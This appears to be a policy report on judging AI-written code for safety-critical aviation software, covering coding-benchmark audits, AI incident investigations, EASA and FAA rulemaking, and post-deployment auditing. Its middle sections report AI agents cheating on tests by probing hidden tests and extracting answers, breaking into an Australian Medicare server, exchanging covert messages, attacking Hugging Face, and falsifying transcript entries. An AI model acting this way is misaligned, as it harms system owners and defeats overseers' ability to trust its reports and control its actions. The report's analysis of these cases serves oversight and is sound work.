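An official who has to judge AI-written code will probably want to know how good the model that wrote it is, and most of that information comes from the company that sells the model. When a developer releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities, the dangers the developer looked for and the safeguards it added. The developer picks most of the tests, runs them and decides which results to publish.

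Many of the figures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that a computer marks. In 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, audited two well-known coding benchmarks, one it had created and one it had recommended, and concluded that neither reliably measured coding ability.

### Faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. For each problem, the model gets a description of a fault and the code from before programmers repaired it. The model writes a repair without seeing the tests, and it passes only if the repair passes all of them. Most of the benchmark's flaws come from these tests, because programmers wrote them to check one particular repair rather than every correct one.

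| Fault in the benchmark | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| The tests demand a detail that the description never mentions | Too low |
| The tests check for extra features that the description leaves out | Too low |
| The tests check too little, so an incomplete repair passes | Too high |
| The model saw the answer during training | Too high |

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In one, the tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that a programmer working from the description would have no reason to choose.

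Those 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best model had reached 80.9%. A model with that score could have solved nearly all the sound problems while appearing to fail almost one in five overall.

But some models solved problems that should have been almost impossible, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one case, its written reasoning showed that it knew about a setting the problem didn't mention because it remembered the notes to a later version of the software. Solving those 31 problems adds 6.2 percentage points to a model's score, slightly more than the best score on the benchmark had risen in the previous six months. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash to recite parts of the problems or their solutions. An official comparing two models' scores would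 not know whether one model was better at programming or had seen more of the answers.

For the audit, OpenAI picked problems that a model often failed. This is a good way to find tests that reject correct programs, but it probably missed many tests that are so easy that they accept wrong ones. Tests that accept wrong programs are more dangerous for safety-critical software.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public problems are broken and retracts the advice. If that estimate is right, a model that passed 80.3% of the problems must have passed at least 75 broken ones. It may have guessed or remembered what the tests required, or passed because the tests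 were weak. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

The second audit also compared human reviewers with AI ones. An automatic filter flagged 286 problems. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, while engineers judged 249 broken. The two groups differed most over tests that check too little. Engineers reported this fault more than any other, in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. The comparison covers only one benchmark and one set of agents, but it is a reason not to let a model decide whether the tests for a safety-critical program are thorough enough.

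OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both audits. They affect release decisions as well as sales claims, because the company uses such benchmarks to help decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. An official could trust bad code because a score is too high, or a dangerous ability could go unnoticed because a score is too low.

### Three results for one model

Outside testers have trouble with scoring too. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

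Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. On one task it used its trial submissions to learn about the hidden tests, and on another it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
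| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure |

A hypothetical example shows why the results differ so much. Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves two without cheating, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the tester discards those attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the last rule puts the success rate above 50%, the level at which the tester would credit the model with tasks of this length.

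The right rule for scoring cheating depends on what the reader wants to know. A buyer who needs working code should count it as failure, while someone worried about what the model could break into should count it as evidence of skill. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust, but it still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It based that judgment partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so even the outside assessment relied in part on the developer's own figures.

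Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and METR saw Sol reasoning about its test environment.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

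METR did find it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught Sol misbehaving and trying to conceal it, and that OpenAI had told METR. If later models appeared to misbehave much less, METR could become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. This concern is sensible, but it makes incident counts hard to use, since a falling count could mean either that the model had improved or that the monitoring had stopped working. OpenAI could help show which explanation is right by planting staged incidents in its records and reporting how many its monitors caught.

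### The breach of an Australian government website

A system card describes a model that its developer is releasing. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the public models broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Officials could not have learned of the break-in from published system cards.

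The agent's task was to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, it first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare statistics server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI told the agency responsible for the server it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

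| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June UTC) | The agent breaks into the website | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The news reaches the Prime Minister's office | 92 |
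| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of test and training runs, which may explain much of the first 54 days of the delay. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, since the company already knew which agency it had to tell. For comparison, the American road safety regulator gives carmakers five days to report a serious crash. OpenAI later admitted to an Australian inquiry that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

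The government was also slow. OpenAI wrote to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and the warning took nine days to get from there to the Prime Minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay but said investigators would also ask why government systems had missed the breach, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports. Services Australia, which owned the server, learned of the break-in from OpenAI, whose agent had carried it out.

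OpenAI disclosed another incident late. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company stayed quiet for weeks about a group of its agents that had taken over a German wiki and used it to exchange messages.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach but did not publish the findings. According to the headline of Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), Australia is requiring developers to report AI incidents, but the recommendation quoted in the article is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with a deadline. The government also plans a dedicated AI regulator and significant penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Any legislation would come in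 2027.

### Six days inside OpenAI

The public knows far more about another incident because OpenAI let outsiders investigate it. In July 2026 the company gave tens of thousands of agents a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible, and many of the agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data, to find out how the test's scoring worked.

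Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the attack for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, between 29 July and 16 August, because the company invited them back twice after they raised questions about its data. They published on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended, whereas the inquiry into the British air traffic control failure took more than 14 months.

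METR has also described what a thorough investigation of this kind would need, according to The Decoder. The team at OpenAI had only some of these things.

| What METR says investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | They could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI had deactivated |
| Complete records, or the means to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing a small part |
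| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, because the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |

Wijk and his colleagues could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They got a much broader set on the third visit. To check how complete it was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. However, the messages also came from OpenAI, so the check compared one set of the company's records with another.

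The records were not entirely trustworthy, because some agents had worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. The team found such false entries, all small and easy to spot, in about 7% of the transcripts. It found no sign that any agent had hidden something larger, but could not rule it out.

Most transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on Sol to analyse them, even though about 5% of the agents under investigation were copies of Sol. Sol made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies from Sol but were not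 confident that they would have noticed any. People wrote the report and checked what they could, but they depended on a product of the company they were investigating.

The agreed scope left out several questions a regulator would ask first, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security damage went and whether its planned repairs were adequate. It also left out whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. By the team's last visit, OpenAI's security staff had recorded the Medicare breach.

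OpenAI could remove any confidential information from the report. The investigators also say they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and the report is detailed and often unflattering, so there is little reason to think OpenAI dictated it. But investigators who need an invitation are in a weaker position than Britain's nuclear regulator was at Sizewell B.

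Bodies that test several companies' models can help show whether a problem is widespread. Researchers at OpenAI told Wijk and his colleagues that the company's models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. The investigators add that other companies' agents have done so too, and link to an incident report from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute's evidence agrees with OpenAI's account and suggests that the problem is not limited to one developer, which no company could have established from its own records alone.

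### A good model can write a bad program

Even an honest, flawless evaluation of a model would not show that a particular program is safe. Suppose a benchmark had no faulty tests and a model solved all 500 problems. By the 3/p rule, this would show with 95% confidence only that the model fails on less than 0.6% of similar problems. A company that gave it 1,000 similar pieces of work could still get about six failures. Air traffic control software is not very similar to the 500 problems, which came from general-purpose Python projects that did not have to meet a regulator's safety standard.

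A benchmark score is also an average over many programs, while a regulator approves one program at a time. A strong model may get that program wrong, and a weaker one may get it right after many attempts. FORGE's robot controllers, for example, passed their proof checks only after repeated attempts. The evidence for those programs came from the checks and did not depend on the model's benchmark scores.

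Benchmarks also count passing the tests as success, which is a low standard for software of this kind. The earlier rule for reverse thrust required the left or right wheels to be on the ground and the pilot to have pulled the lever. A model that had access to the four tests for that rule could write a program that requires the lever and *exactly one* set of wheels on the ground. That program would pass all four tests and satisfy the strictest coverage rule in aviation, but it would block reverse thrust whenever both sets of wheels were down, as they are for most of a normal landing run. Any sensible tester would add that case, but the missing case may be much less obvious in a decision with twenty conditions.

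The published results may not apply to the model as the supplier used it, because the supplier may have had a different version, given it different instructions or connected it to other tools. METR notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The supplier would need to keep a record of the exact version and instructions with the code for an official to know which evaluation was relevant.

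Model evaluations are still useful to the people who check the code. METR's finding that Sol looked for hidden tests is a good reason to keep acceptance tests on a computer the model cannot reach, and to write some of them after the code is finished. An evaluation can also be evidence about the development method, which is covered by the production half of the British nuclear regulator's two-part test.

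A supplier could get better evidence by giving the model requirements from the supplier's old safety-critical projects, then running the programs it writes against tests that have caught real faults. The supplier should keep those projects out of the model's training data and would have to repeat the trial whenever the developer changed the model.

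## Rules for AI in aviation and how long they take to write

By late 2026, neither the FAA nor EASA had final general rules for learned components in aircraft or air traffic control. A committee of engineers began work on an industry standard in 2019 and plans to publish it on December 31, 2026. The drafts give detailed guidance on how to gather evidence about a learned component, but much less for an official who has to judge AI-written code.

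### Seven years of drafts

RTCA published the software standard DO-178B in 1992 and took 19 years to replace it with DO-178C. Work on the standard for learned components is moving faster. A joint committee of the engineering association SAE International and the European aviation standards body EUROCAE is writing it. It will be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

| Date | Step | Position in late 2026 |
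|---|---|---|
| 1992 | RTCA publishes DO-178B | Replaced in 2011 |
| 2011 | RTCA publishes DO-178C | In use |
| 2019 | SAE and EUROCAE set up their committee | ED-324 is a draft, due on 31 December |
| 2020 | EASA publishes its first AI roadmap | EASA replaced it in May 2023 |
| March 2024 | EASA publishes Issue 02 of its guidance, or "concept paper" | Basis for the draft rules |
| 2024 | The FAA publishes Version I of its AI roadmap | Apparently still the current version |
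| November 2025 | EASA publishes draft rules, NPA 2025-07 | Comment period over; replies still awaited in September |
| June 2026 | EASA publishes a draft of Issue 03 | Comments closed in August |

The committee did not publish an agreed vocabulary until December 2024. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) told an FAA meeting that they aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. By late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed the standard for the end of December and a companion report of worked examples for June 2027. The report's new date is about a year later than planned, so the first companies to use the standard may not have the examples.

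NPA 2025-07 is general and does not change the rules for any particular kind of aviation. When it came out, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would do that in 2026. The second proposal had still not appeared in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) gives dates for other rules, which suggest how long the remaining work could take. Rules on keeping electric and hybrid aircraft airworthy took 37 months to go from EASA's draft to a European Commission regulation. A rule allowing airliners to use a newer collision-avoidance system, ACAS Xa, took 22 months. If EASA had published its second AI proposal in December 2026, the same intervals would put the final law between October 2028 and January 2030. Some of the plan's tasks are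 much quicker, but they mostly bring existing rules into line with a new law.

The FAA started later. In spring 2022, an industry subcommittee asked it to publish a phased plan (Pham, 2023, *Roadmap to AI/ML at the FAA*). Trung Pham, the agency's chief adviser on AI, joined that June. Writing began in May 2023 (Pham, 2024, *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*). The result was a 31-page strategy (AIN, 2024, *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*). It sets out principles and next steps but does not give manufacturers a method for getting a product approved.

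Research can also be slow to reach the public. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on how to test airborne AI, is dated June 2026 but covers work that ended in September 2024.

Regulators can act sooner for a single product. In April 2022 EASA issued *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, a special condition (a set of extra requirements for a novel design). EASA issued it because its rules for small aeroplanes did not adequately cover how an AI system explains its output. A special condition lets an applicant start before general rules exist, but EASA then has to work out more of the details case by case.

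### Levels of human involvement

EASA classifies AI into four levels by how much it leaves for people to do. EASA (2026) summarised these levels for a conference of aviation authorities. The examples here are invented.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Software sorts last year's traffic records |
| 1 | Helps a person understand a situation or decide | A traffic manager reads a forecast and decides whether to delay flights |
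| 2 | Acts automatically while a person oversees it | The system delays flights, and the manager can cancel the delays |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | The system delays flights overnight with nobody watching |

Going by the FAA's description, SMART would be at level 1. The levels describe who acts, which is a poor guide to how much harm a mistake could do. A level 1 forecast that managers have stopped questioning could do more damage than a level 2 system that moves departures by a minute or two. EASA recognises part of this problem. It warns in its paper that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the person's role is realistic when things go wrong.

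### Learning assurance for a traffic forecast

EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for the evidence that a developer has trained and checked a learned component properly. Engineers often draw ordinary software development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through the tests. A joint study for EASA in 2020 changed the V to a W, because the developer of a learned component has to verify it once after training and again after converting it into the software that will run in service.

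Suppose a supplier trains a model to predict, two hours ahead, how many aircraft will enter one block of airspace in a given hour. The figures in this example are invented.

The supplier first defines the operating domain, the conditions in which the model is supposed to work. Here, it covers up to 70 aircraft an hour, in any season and any weather, with weather data no more than 15 minutes old. The supplier also sets a limit on error: the forecast can be too low by more than five aircraft in at most 1% of hours. Forecasts that are too low matter most because they can leave a controller with more traffic than planned.

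The supplier next checks three years of records, or 26,280 hours, for errors and for gaps in their coverage of the operating domain. Only 200 hours combine heavy traffic with thunderstorms. The supplier sets aside a fifth of the days for the final test and uses them for nothing else. It splits the records by whole days because traffic is similar from one hour to the next. If consecutive hours were divided between the training and test data, the model could score well just by memorizing the training data.

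During training, the supplier records the data, settings and random starting values so that another engineer can repeat the work. It uses data from a third set of days to choose between candidate models, then freezes the chosen model.

The final test covers 5,256 hours. The forecast is far too low in 42 of them, or 0.8%, which meets the requirement. But managers most need a forecast when there are both heavy traffic and storms, and in the 40 test hours with both, the forecast is far too low in six, or 15%.

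The supplier could exclude such storms from the operating domain and have the program display no forecast during them, or it could collect more data. By the 3/p rule, showing that the failure rate in storms is no more than 1% takes about 300 storm hours without a failure. This airspace has about 67 storm hours a year, so collecting enough would take four and a half years even if every new hour went into the test. It would take longer still because hours from the same storm are not independent.

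The supplier also tests robustness by altering the inputs. It might delete one airline's flight plans or move a storm ten miles, then check that the forecast changes by a sensible amount. EASA managed a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find practical methods for testing robustness and for judging whether data are representative.

Converting the model for service can introduce new faults, for example by rounding numbers differently or treating a missing value as zero, so the supplier repeats the 5,256 hours of testing on the converted version. People who did not train the model check the data and the training records.

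EASA also wants explanations that suit the person receiving them. A manager can compare "58 aircraft, probably 51 to 66, including 12 avoiding a storm to the west" with the weather map, but has little way to judge "58 aircraft" alone. An accident investigator needs the stored inputs and the exact version of the model. Explanations can mislead because they often come from a separate calculation that only approximates what the model did.

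Once the model is in service, the operator compares each forecast with the traffic that arrives. At a 1% failure rate, there should be about seven serious underestimates in a 720-hour month. Twenty would be a warning, unless one long storm caused most of them. If an airline opens a new hub nearby, the old data may no longer describe the traffic, and the supplier will have to retrain the model. Retraining produces a new model, which needs to be verified again.

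The method suits this forecast well, because a 1% requirement is modest and the forecast can be checked within hours. It would be less useful for a network that must fail no more than once in a billion hours, because good records of the training data do not shorten the test times that Butler and Finelli calculated.

### What the drafts leave out

NPA 2025-07 covers levels 1 and 2. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the NPA deals with models that learn from labelled examples or find patterns in unlabelled data. It leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The draft of Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning, AI based on explicit logic, and level 3 (EASA, 2026). The guidance had already grown from 174 pages in EASA's *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* to 283 in EASA's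 *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned" AI, which its designer controls and keeps fixed, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in service. The FAA wants different methods for each. If the traffic forecast kept learning, its final test would be nearly worthless, because the system in use would soon differ from the version that passed. EASA's learning assurance also works best for a model that stays fixed after verification.

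EASA's draft rules do not yet cover language models, but *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, lists them among the kinds of AI that need guidance. The operating domain, meaning the conditions a system is designed to work in, will be a difficult part of that guidance. A supplier can hardly list everything someone might type into a language model, whereas it can list the conditions for a traffic forecast.

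These texts mostly do not cover AI-written code. An ordinary program written by a language model contains nothing learned when it runs in service, so learning assurance does not apply to it, though DO-178C still does. EASA's 2026 conference paper suggests that an AI tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but should need it if people rely on the output without such checks. That is sensible and close to the existing rule. But the paper does not say whether a second language model could do the independent checking, which a supplier with half a million lines of new code would most want to know.

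The FAA has said little about its use of AI for coding. FedScoop's *In deploying AI, the Federal Aviation Administration faces unique challenges* reported in 2024 that agency staff had removed a mention of ChatGPT for software coding from a public list of the FAA's AI uses. The FAA and its parent department declined to give details. The entry does not show that ChatGPT wrote any air traffic software, but the FAA could easily have given an explanation.

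The FAA's roadmap is about aircraft and related systems used in flight, so it would not cover SMART or the planned common automation platform. In 2024 the agency said it was preparing a separate AI strategy for its wider work. A U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) policy applies to the department's internal uses of AI, which could include SMART, but not to approving industry's products. The SAE and EUROCAE committee covers aircraft and ground systems.

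### Europe's rules for air traffic equipment

Under older European rules, manufacturers and air traffic providers declared that their own equipment met the requirements, and national authorities supervised them. Two regulations from 2023 gave EASA a much larger role and created three routes to approval.

| Route | Who makes the finding | Typical equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | EASA | Systems that controllers use to separate aircraft or talk to pilots |
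| Declaration of design compliance | A design organisation that EASA has approved | Navigation and surveillance equipment |
| Statement of compliance | Usually the air traffic provider | Most other equipment, including tools for managing traffic flow |

A learned component that advised controllers on separation would therefore go to EASA. The traffic forecast would probably need only a statement from the provider that wanted to use it, much as the FAA itself judges SMART. But European providers answer to a separate regulator, which can question the statement. EASA consulted on updated technical specifications for all three routes from December 2025 to March 2026.

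The AI rules will have to fit into this system. EASA's plan for the rulemaking task, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 regulations and sets of rules that EASA intends to amend, including both 2023 regulations and those on controllers' licences. Having so many rules to amend explains some of the delay.

The EU AI Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI, such as those for risk management, data, transparency and human oversight. For aviation, Article 108 of the Act instead amends EASA's founding regulation so that future aviation rules must take those requirements into account. A company building a learned component for an airliner will therefore meet most of the Act's requirements through EASA's rules, once EASA has finished writing them. Meanwhile, the negotiating text of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends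 both the Act and EASA's founding regulation.

### The people who would judge the evidence

Neither agency appears to publish how many AI specialists it employs. The FAA did not answer FedScoop's questions about its AI staff in 2024 and would not make Pham available for an interview. In its roadmap, the FAA lists workforce readiness as one of five areas for action and commits to improving staff knowledge and experience. It gained one senior specialist by creating Pham's post, but it also needs staff to review applications.

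FAA staff got limited practice with AI from the agency's own use of it. An academic who saw documents about a tool for classifying runway incidents told FedScoop that the tool's algorithms dated from the 1990s and early 2000s. About 175 employees could use another tool to search regulations, but together they used it fewer than 20 times a week.

EASA gets much of its expertise through partnerships. It carried out the neural-network studies with Daedalean, which was developing such networks for aircraft. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis did the MLEAP research. The two chairs of EUROCAE's AI group come from Airbus and Thales, which makes air traffic control systems. The companies know the technology best, so EASA should involve them in writing the rules. But some of them will later apply for approval under those rules, so EASA also needs enough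 specialists of its own to notice when a proposed test is too easy.

Published audits contain little information about AI skills at either agency. The reviews of the 737 MAX found that the FAA had too few engineers overseeing Boeing and too few human-factors specialists, and both shortages would matter for AI as well. A useful audit would measure how many of an agency's staff would think to look at the storms separately when given the test results for the traffic forecast.

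### Slow rules and fast models

EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments in August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5. By June 2026, METR was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, and ED-324 was still a draft. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* page says the roadmap will be amended every year, but in August 2026 the page still offered the May 2023 edition.

This gap matters less for learned components than it seems to. A traffic forecasting model does not change when OpenAI releases a new chatbot, and the steps of learning assurance would have worked as well for a model from 2020 as for one from 2026. The gap matters more for AI-written code, because a supplier can switch to a new language model every few months. Rules about checking the code would last longer than detailed guidance about one model's weaknesses, which could be out of date before a committee had agreed on it.

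Defenders of the present pace can point to aviation's safety record, which the FAA attributes to clear responsibilities, disciplined engineering, thorough testing and the management of risks in service. None of these requires a standard to take seven years, but slow drafting may help because it gives manufacturers and regulators time to find out what doesn't work. That time matters because aircraft approved under a bad rule may fly for decades. The FAA also wants to start with low-risk uses and apply what it learns to riskier ones, a deliberately gradual approach.

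This is a good argument when applied to equipment on board aircraft, because a manufacturer can't install a new system without approval. Until the rules are written, passengers fly with the old system, even if the new one is safer. The FAA's roadmap describes ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xa, as using risk models developed through machine learning. EASA began work on allowing ACAS Xa in December 2019, and the regulation came more than five years later.

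The argument is much weaker for planning tools on the ground. The FAA took SMART from first use to national use in 50 days, without waiting for a standard on learned components. When an operator can use a tool before the standard exists, a slow standard delays only the outside check. EASA's 2026 conference paper includes a page of questions for authorities to ask about any AI system, covering its limits, test evidence, the role of its users and how the operator will detect faults in service. An operator could publish its answers before first use, without waiting for ED-324.

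## What auditing a system after deployment would require

A regulator approves one version of a program. If the supplier then uses AI to change the program every week, the approved version is soon replaced. Auditing after deployment means independently examining a system in service, including its changes, records and failures. Most of the evidence about how this could work for AI comes from medical devices and from new laws on the companies that develop AI models.

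### What an auditor needs

An auditor needs the source code of every release and a list of what changed. For AI-written code, the list should name the model, the instructions it received and the people who checked the result. For a machine-learned component, the auditor needs the model's weights, its training data, and logs of its inputs and outputs in service. Auditors should hold their own copies, because a right to request records can lead to a dispute over who owns them, as it did after the FAA's November outage.

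The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, shows how hard it is to write such a right into law. It gives auditors of AI developers access to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, but lets the developer restrict copying and note-taking. Michael Barr's team managed well enough when it studied Toyota's code in a secure room, but it had 18 months. An auditor with a few weeks and no notes would struggle to compare this month's release with last month's.

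Auditors also need a replica, a test copy of the system to run on recorded data. Suppose they replay a month of traffic through the old and new versions of a planning tool, and 12 of 30,000 recommendations differ (invented figures). They can study those 12 in an afternoon, while finding the same differences by reading code might take weeks. But a replica leaves out whatever its builders did not think to copy. The router in Arkansas failed partly because of a fault in its fibre line, and a replica with a fault-free line would not have shown the problem.

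Incident reports have to include near misses as well as accidents. The Illinois Act requires AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, or within 24 if people are in imminent danger. But most of the incidents it defines involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare website hurt nobody, so OpenAI would probably not have had to report it under this law. The 72 hours also start only when the developer learns enough to believe an incident has happened, and OpenAI may have taken as long as 54 days to discover the break-in.

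An employee may know about a fault that appears in no log. The Illinois Act requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting process, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform the directors every quarter, except any director the report accuses. Staff can also call the attorney general's hotline. These channels are for employees who handle the risk of critical incidents, and the state's general whistleblower law covers other employees. The Act would not cover a programmer at a company that makes air traffic software unless that company also trained very large AI models.

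Someone also has to be able to act on what the auditors find. The mildest step is to freeze new releases, which leaves the current service running. Rolling back to the previous version is quick only if the operator has kept it ready and it can still read the system's data. Shutting the system down is the last resort because losing a service can itself cause a crisis, as it did when the British flight-planning system stopped. The Illinois Act relies on fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its audit rule covers only companies with revenue above $500 million, so a first fine would be less than 0.2% of any covered company's annual revenue.

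Illinois charges large developers for the cost of running its law. Each pays a share of the state's estimate of that cost, plus any shortfall from earlier years. An aviation regulator could charge suppliers for each release it reviews, so that its budget would grow with its workload and it could pay engineers enough to keep them. But suppliers could then save money by bundling dozens of changes into one big release, which is harder to review.

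### How the number of reviews grows

Suppose a supplier issues one release a week and auditors take four weeks to review each one. Four reviews are then always open. At ten releases a week, forty are open. The general rule is:

*reviews open = releases per week × weeks per review*

If each review occupies two engineers for four weeks, the regulator needs 8 engineers to keep up with one release a week and 80 to keep up with ten. With only 8 engineers, it would still finish one review a week, so at ten releases a week its backlog would grow by nine a week and reach 468 after a year. The last release in that backlog would wait nine years for its review.

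Even 80 engineers would not solve the whole problem, because the supplier would issue another 40 releases during each review. The regulator could hold back every release until its review ended, but that would delay urgent repairs by a month. Or it could allow releases to go ahead, in which case it would be reviewing versions no longer in use. Those reviews would still find faults that had carried over into later versions, but only after people had relied on the faulty software for weeks.

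Sorting the changes by risk shortens the queue far more than hiring does. The figures in this example are invented.

| Kind of change | Releases a week | Weeks per review | Reviews open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, such as new wording on a screen | 7 | Automatic checks only | 0 |
| Moderate, such as retraining a forecast on newer data | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Serious, such as a new function | 1 | 4 | 4 |
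| Total | 10 | | 6 |

The regulator now needs 12 engineers instead of 80, but this arrangement depends on releases being sorted correctly into routine and serious changes. The supplier makes 364 releases a year that are classed as routine. If one in twenty of these is a serious change, about 18 a year will go into service without a proper review.

To check the sorting, the auditors could pick one in ten of the releases labeled routine at random and give it the full four-week review. This would add about three reviews open at any time. If all 36 releases picked in a year are in fact routine, the 3/p rule supports the claim that the supplier mislabels fewer than about 8% of the releases it calls routine. That could still be 30 a year, so the auditors would need several years of clean results, or a larger sample, to be confident that the rate is lower.

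Fifty small releases may also add up to a very different program, even if no single one looked serious. Auditors should therefore compare each new version with both the previous version and the last one they fully reviewed.

### Changes agreed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a formal way to do this sorting. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA ordinarily assesses a device at one point in time and assumes it will stay largely the same. A manufacturer must usually apply again to make a significant change. In 2019 the FDA proposed letting manufacturers describe future changes to AI devices in advance, and Congress put such plans into law in December 2022.

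Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer can make planned changes without a new application once the FDA has authorised the plan. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects.

The plan can also cover changes that the software makes automatically, but only if they are made as the plan describes. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan does not give blanket permission for a device to learn by itself, take on new uses or receive any new model the maker chooses.

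The law also limits how far a series of small changes to one device can lower the standard for the next. The FDA clears many devices because they are equivalent to older ones. If the older device has a change plan, the FDA compares the new device with the version it originally authorised, before any changes under the plan.

Fibresolve, a device that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease, has changed under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for ruling it out in patients who do not have it. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The new version also had to perform at least about as well as the old one in separate groups of patients.

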